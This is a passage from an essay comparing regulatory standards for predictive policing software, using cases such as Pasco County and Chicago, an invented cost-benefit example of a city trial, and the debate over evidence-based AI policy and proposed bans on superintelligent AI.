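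The standards differ most in how they would treat Shreveport's crime maps. Amnesty's recommended ban covers predictions about locations as well as people, so it would include such maps, which the EU chose to leave out of its ban. But someone who objects only to judging individuals could accept them. Wang and colleagues exclude PredPol from their argument because it makes no decisions about individuals. An approval agency modelled on drug regulation would still not allow the maps.

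All four standards would eventually rule out the Pasco County visits, but at very different times. The sheriff's deputies would never have started the visits under the rights or approval standard, while under the caution standard they could have continued until someone exposed the harm, as they did for years.

Whether Chicago's list was justified depends on what the police did with the names. Wang and colleagues require stronger justification for systems that impose burdens than for those that offer opportunities. If the city had used the list only to offer jobs and therapy to likely victims, the list would have needed much less justification.

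### Two kinds of mistake

A government can prohibit something useful or permit something harmful. Suppose a system would be worth B a year if it helps and would cost H a year if it harms, and that the chance of harm is p. Permitting it is the better bet when

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H)

If permitting a harmful system is as bad as blocking a beneficial one, the government should permit the system whenever harm is less likely than not. If it is nine times as bad, the chance of harm must be below 10 percent. A rule about the burden of proof is therefore partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. Supporters of the rights standard would not apply the formula to some uses, because they don't think fewer burglaries elsewhere can make up for an unlawful visit to a family's home.

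The benefit in this formula is the gain over the best alternative. That gain is small for patrol software because police can already use hot spot maps. If the Los Angeles trial's estimates are right, a ban that still allowed ordinary maps would forgo a reduction in crime of only about 4 percent.

The harm from banning a useful system or allowing a harmful one can be hard to see. A burglary victim doesn't know whether a better forecast would have put a police car on the street that night. Someone whom officers visit every week may not know that a score caused the visits. Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because patients harmed by an approved drug can make headlines, while patients who would have benefited from a rejected one are hard to identify. Police chiefs may face the opposite pressure, because voters blame them when crime rises, while the people on a predictive policing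 list are few and often have little political influence.

The mistakes also differ in how easily a government can undo them. A city can switch off a patrol map overnight, but it can't give back months spent in jail or undo a family's decision to move away. A government can repeal a ban, but a complete ban stops researchers from collecting the evidence that might justify repeal. Contracts and staff who rely on it also make a permitted system harder to change.

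### An invented city decides

A time-limited trial can be worth more than adopting or rejecting a system outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city planning for the next ten years thinks a forecasting system has a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, it will be worth $2 million a year in prevented crime after all costs. If it doesn't, the city will lose $1 million a year in fees, wasted patrols and needless stops.

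If the city prohibits the system, it neither gains nor loses anything. If it adopts the system now, its expected loss is $100,000 a year (0.3 × $2 million − 0.7 × $1 million = −$100,000).

The city could instead use the system for half its patrols for two years and pay evaluators $500,000. The expected loss from the patrols is $100,000, so the trial costs $600,000 in all. The city then keeps the system for the other eight years only if the trial finds a benefit. Suppose the trial has a power of 0.8 and wrongly passes a useless system 5 percent of the time. The expected value of those eight years, in millions of dollars, is

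0.3 × 0.8 × 2 × 8 − 0.7 × 0.05 × 1 × 8 = 3.56

| Decision | Expected result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Prohibit now | $0 |
| Adopt now | Loss of $1.0 million |
| Two-year trial with power of 0.8 | Gain of about $3.0 million |
| Two-year trial with power of 0.1 | Loss of $0.4 million |

The strong trial is the best choice. The weak one is worse than an immediate ban because, with a power of 0.1, the city pays for evidence that will rarely change its decision.

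The 30 percent chance that the system works is a guess, and a police chief and a civil liberties lawyer would guess differently. With these costs, the strong trial beats both alternatives whenever that chance is between about 12 and 59 percent, so people who disagree widely about the software could still agree to test it. Below that range the city should prohibit the system, and above it the city should adopt it without waiting.

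The result also depends on how long the system stays in use. After a successful trial, the city needs about sixteen more months of use to recover the cost. If the vendor replaces the model every year, the evidence may stop applying before then.

If the system picks people for home visits, and a failed version does $10 million of damage a year, the two-year trial has an expected loss of $5.9 million, mostly because the trial itself exposes people to harm. The city should therefore prohibit the system at once. With the other numbers unchanged, the trial is worthwhile only if the damage is below about $4 million a year. A silent test avoids exposing people to harm, but it can only measure accuracy.

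The permission for a trial of this kind needs to include an end date. Without one, the police can keep using the system indefinitely after an inconclusive result, and the city will have adopted it without deciding to.

### Weaknesses of each standard

Rights claims are strongest when they don't depend on whether a system works, as in the Pasco County lawsuit. Amnesty's argument partly does. In its final legal step, Amnesty weighs the harm of profiling against the importance of the aim and the "overarching doubts" about effectiveness. Amnesty also cites research as evidence that predictive policing has failed to reduce crime, but the randomized trials were mostly too small to show that. If a large trial found a clear benefit, Amnesty would lose part of its argument, though it could still object that the benefit came from unequal treatment.

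Even human rights bodies disagree about the standard of evidence. In 2025, the Dutch Institute for Human Rights published a framework for comparing a risk profile with random checks to see whether the profile finds more violations. Amnesty rejects this comparison as a test of whether profiling is justified.

Amnesty's proposal covers hand-written rules as well as trained models, so it could also stop an analyst from using last month's burglary counts to choose next week's patrols. That could end hot spot policing, despite its good record. Supporters might accept that loss because concentrated patrols have also done harm, but they would have to weigh it when assessing the proposal.

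The approval standard depends on how the regulator treats a null result from a trial as weak as Shreveport's. The regulator would reject useful systems if it counted every such result as a failure, and approve useless ones if it accepted any positive result. A vendor that ran 14 small trials of a worthless product, each with a 5 percent chance of a false success, would be more likely than not to get at least one. The regulator would therefore have to see every trial and set a minimum trial size.

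Approval requirements also apply only to new tools. If a city blocks software without requiring hot spot maps in the meantime, sergeants will keep using untested hunches to decide where to send patrols.

The presumption in *Against Predictive Optimization* has less support for minor uses, because Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems where the stakes were high. They accept this limit, and give a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday as an example of a use that needs little justification.

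Under the caution standard, a force with poor records is less likely to be banned from using a system than a force with good ones, because gaps like those in LASER's database make harm difficult to prove. Waiting for proof of harm favours whoever is already using the system, especially if they hold the evidence. Liberty proposes a useful remedy in its campaign for limits on police AI: "If you can't audit it, you can't use it". Under that rule, missing records would be a reason to stop using a system.

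Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard than R Street suggests. Staff in both Pasco County and Chicago reviewed the computer's selections, but this could have helped only if they had been looking for reasons to leave someone alone.

Comparing a system with the practice it replaces requires a measurement of that practice, which police rarely have. The old practice may also be the wrong baseline. The relevant alternative to Pasco County's visits was leaving the families alone, because the visits didn't replace a worse way of visiting them. And if current practice is badly biased, a system can improve on it and still be unfair.

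The New York estimate is hard to apply to policing. Judges must release or detain every defendant, so a better ranking of risk leads directly to different decisions. Police who receive a better forecast still need a response that works. Even in the courts, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whose *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* produced the estimate, say that machine learning is valuable only if researchers are clear about how predictions lead to decisions and find a sound way to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

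Kleinberg and others had argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. To decide whether to take an umbrella, you only need to know whether it will rain, because taking it won't change the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem of that kind in their analysis. Patrolling isn't one, because its purpose is to prevent the predicted crime.

No single standard works for all three programmes, but each has a use. Rights should come first, because some uses, such as repeated home visits to people whom police don't suspect of a particular crime, should be prohibited without a trial. Where the harm is modest and easy to reverse, as with patrol maps, a government should restrict the system to a strong trial against ordinary practice. This combines the comparison standard's question with the approval standard's burden of proof. The two are compatible, and Ludwig supports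 both. Once a system has passed the trial, regulation with audits is enough, and the caution standard becomes reasonable.

Even with this order, people will argue about which uses belong in the first group. A list used for warnings that come with an offer of help is a hard case.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI in general. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard too high makes evidence harder to get.

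Casper and colleagues argue that a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect effects that companies choose not to disclose or that are hard to measure. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. They also point out that the article they criticize did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that future AI rules might affect. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, though it doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

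The most useful part of their reply is a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with a system, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Process rules might require developers to report incidents or assess risks, for example. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

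Rules of this kind would have made police forces much easier to evaluate. A city could require them to save every forecast, record why each person is on a list, and keep a copy of the model. It could do so without proof that the system is harmful, and a force that wants to show that its software works needs the same records.

Process rules can't replace the decision about whether to prohibit a programme. Police forces may ignore the rules, as some divisions did with LASER's written points system, or follow them all while running a programme that should not exist.

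The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Bommasani and many of the same co-authors have since said that policymakers should not wait idly for evidence, and have recommended testing before release, public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. They too warn that industries have used uncertainty to delay action. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it prohibits or tightly limits something.

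Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply different standards to different kinds of AI. *Against Predictive Optimization*, which they co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on developers. In a book that Casper and colleagues criticise, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI, arguing that these estimates are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. The two positions are consistent if the burden of proof depends on a track record, since the decision systems discussed in the paper have one and catastrophes from advanced AI do not. Casper and colleagues would reply that waiting for a track record is dangerous when the first failure could be a disaster.

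### Where the comparison with policing ends

Police patrol the same streets every day, and burglaries are frequent enough to measure, so researchers can randomly assign hundreds of days to policing with or without the predictions, see whether crime changes, and end the trial if it goes badly. The approach works for many other uses of AI with frequent, measurable results, such as checks on benefit claims or decisions about bail, if the people affected have legal protection.

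Comparing outcomes with and without a system doesn't work for the harms behind some proposed bans on the most advanced AI. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reported that November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with traits that might lead to it. Supporters of such bans fear catastrophes, including permanent loss of human control. Nobody can run that comparison on such a system, and a government could not reverse the worst outcome after seeing it.

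A record without disasters is also weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth. At 95 percent confidence, nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent per launch. In the invented city, a trial was worth paying for because a bad result did little harm and the city learned something from it. When a single failure could be irreversible, the trial itself may be dangerous, and a government has to rely on indirect evidence, such as controlled tests of specific abilities and records of smaller failures.
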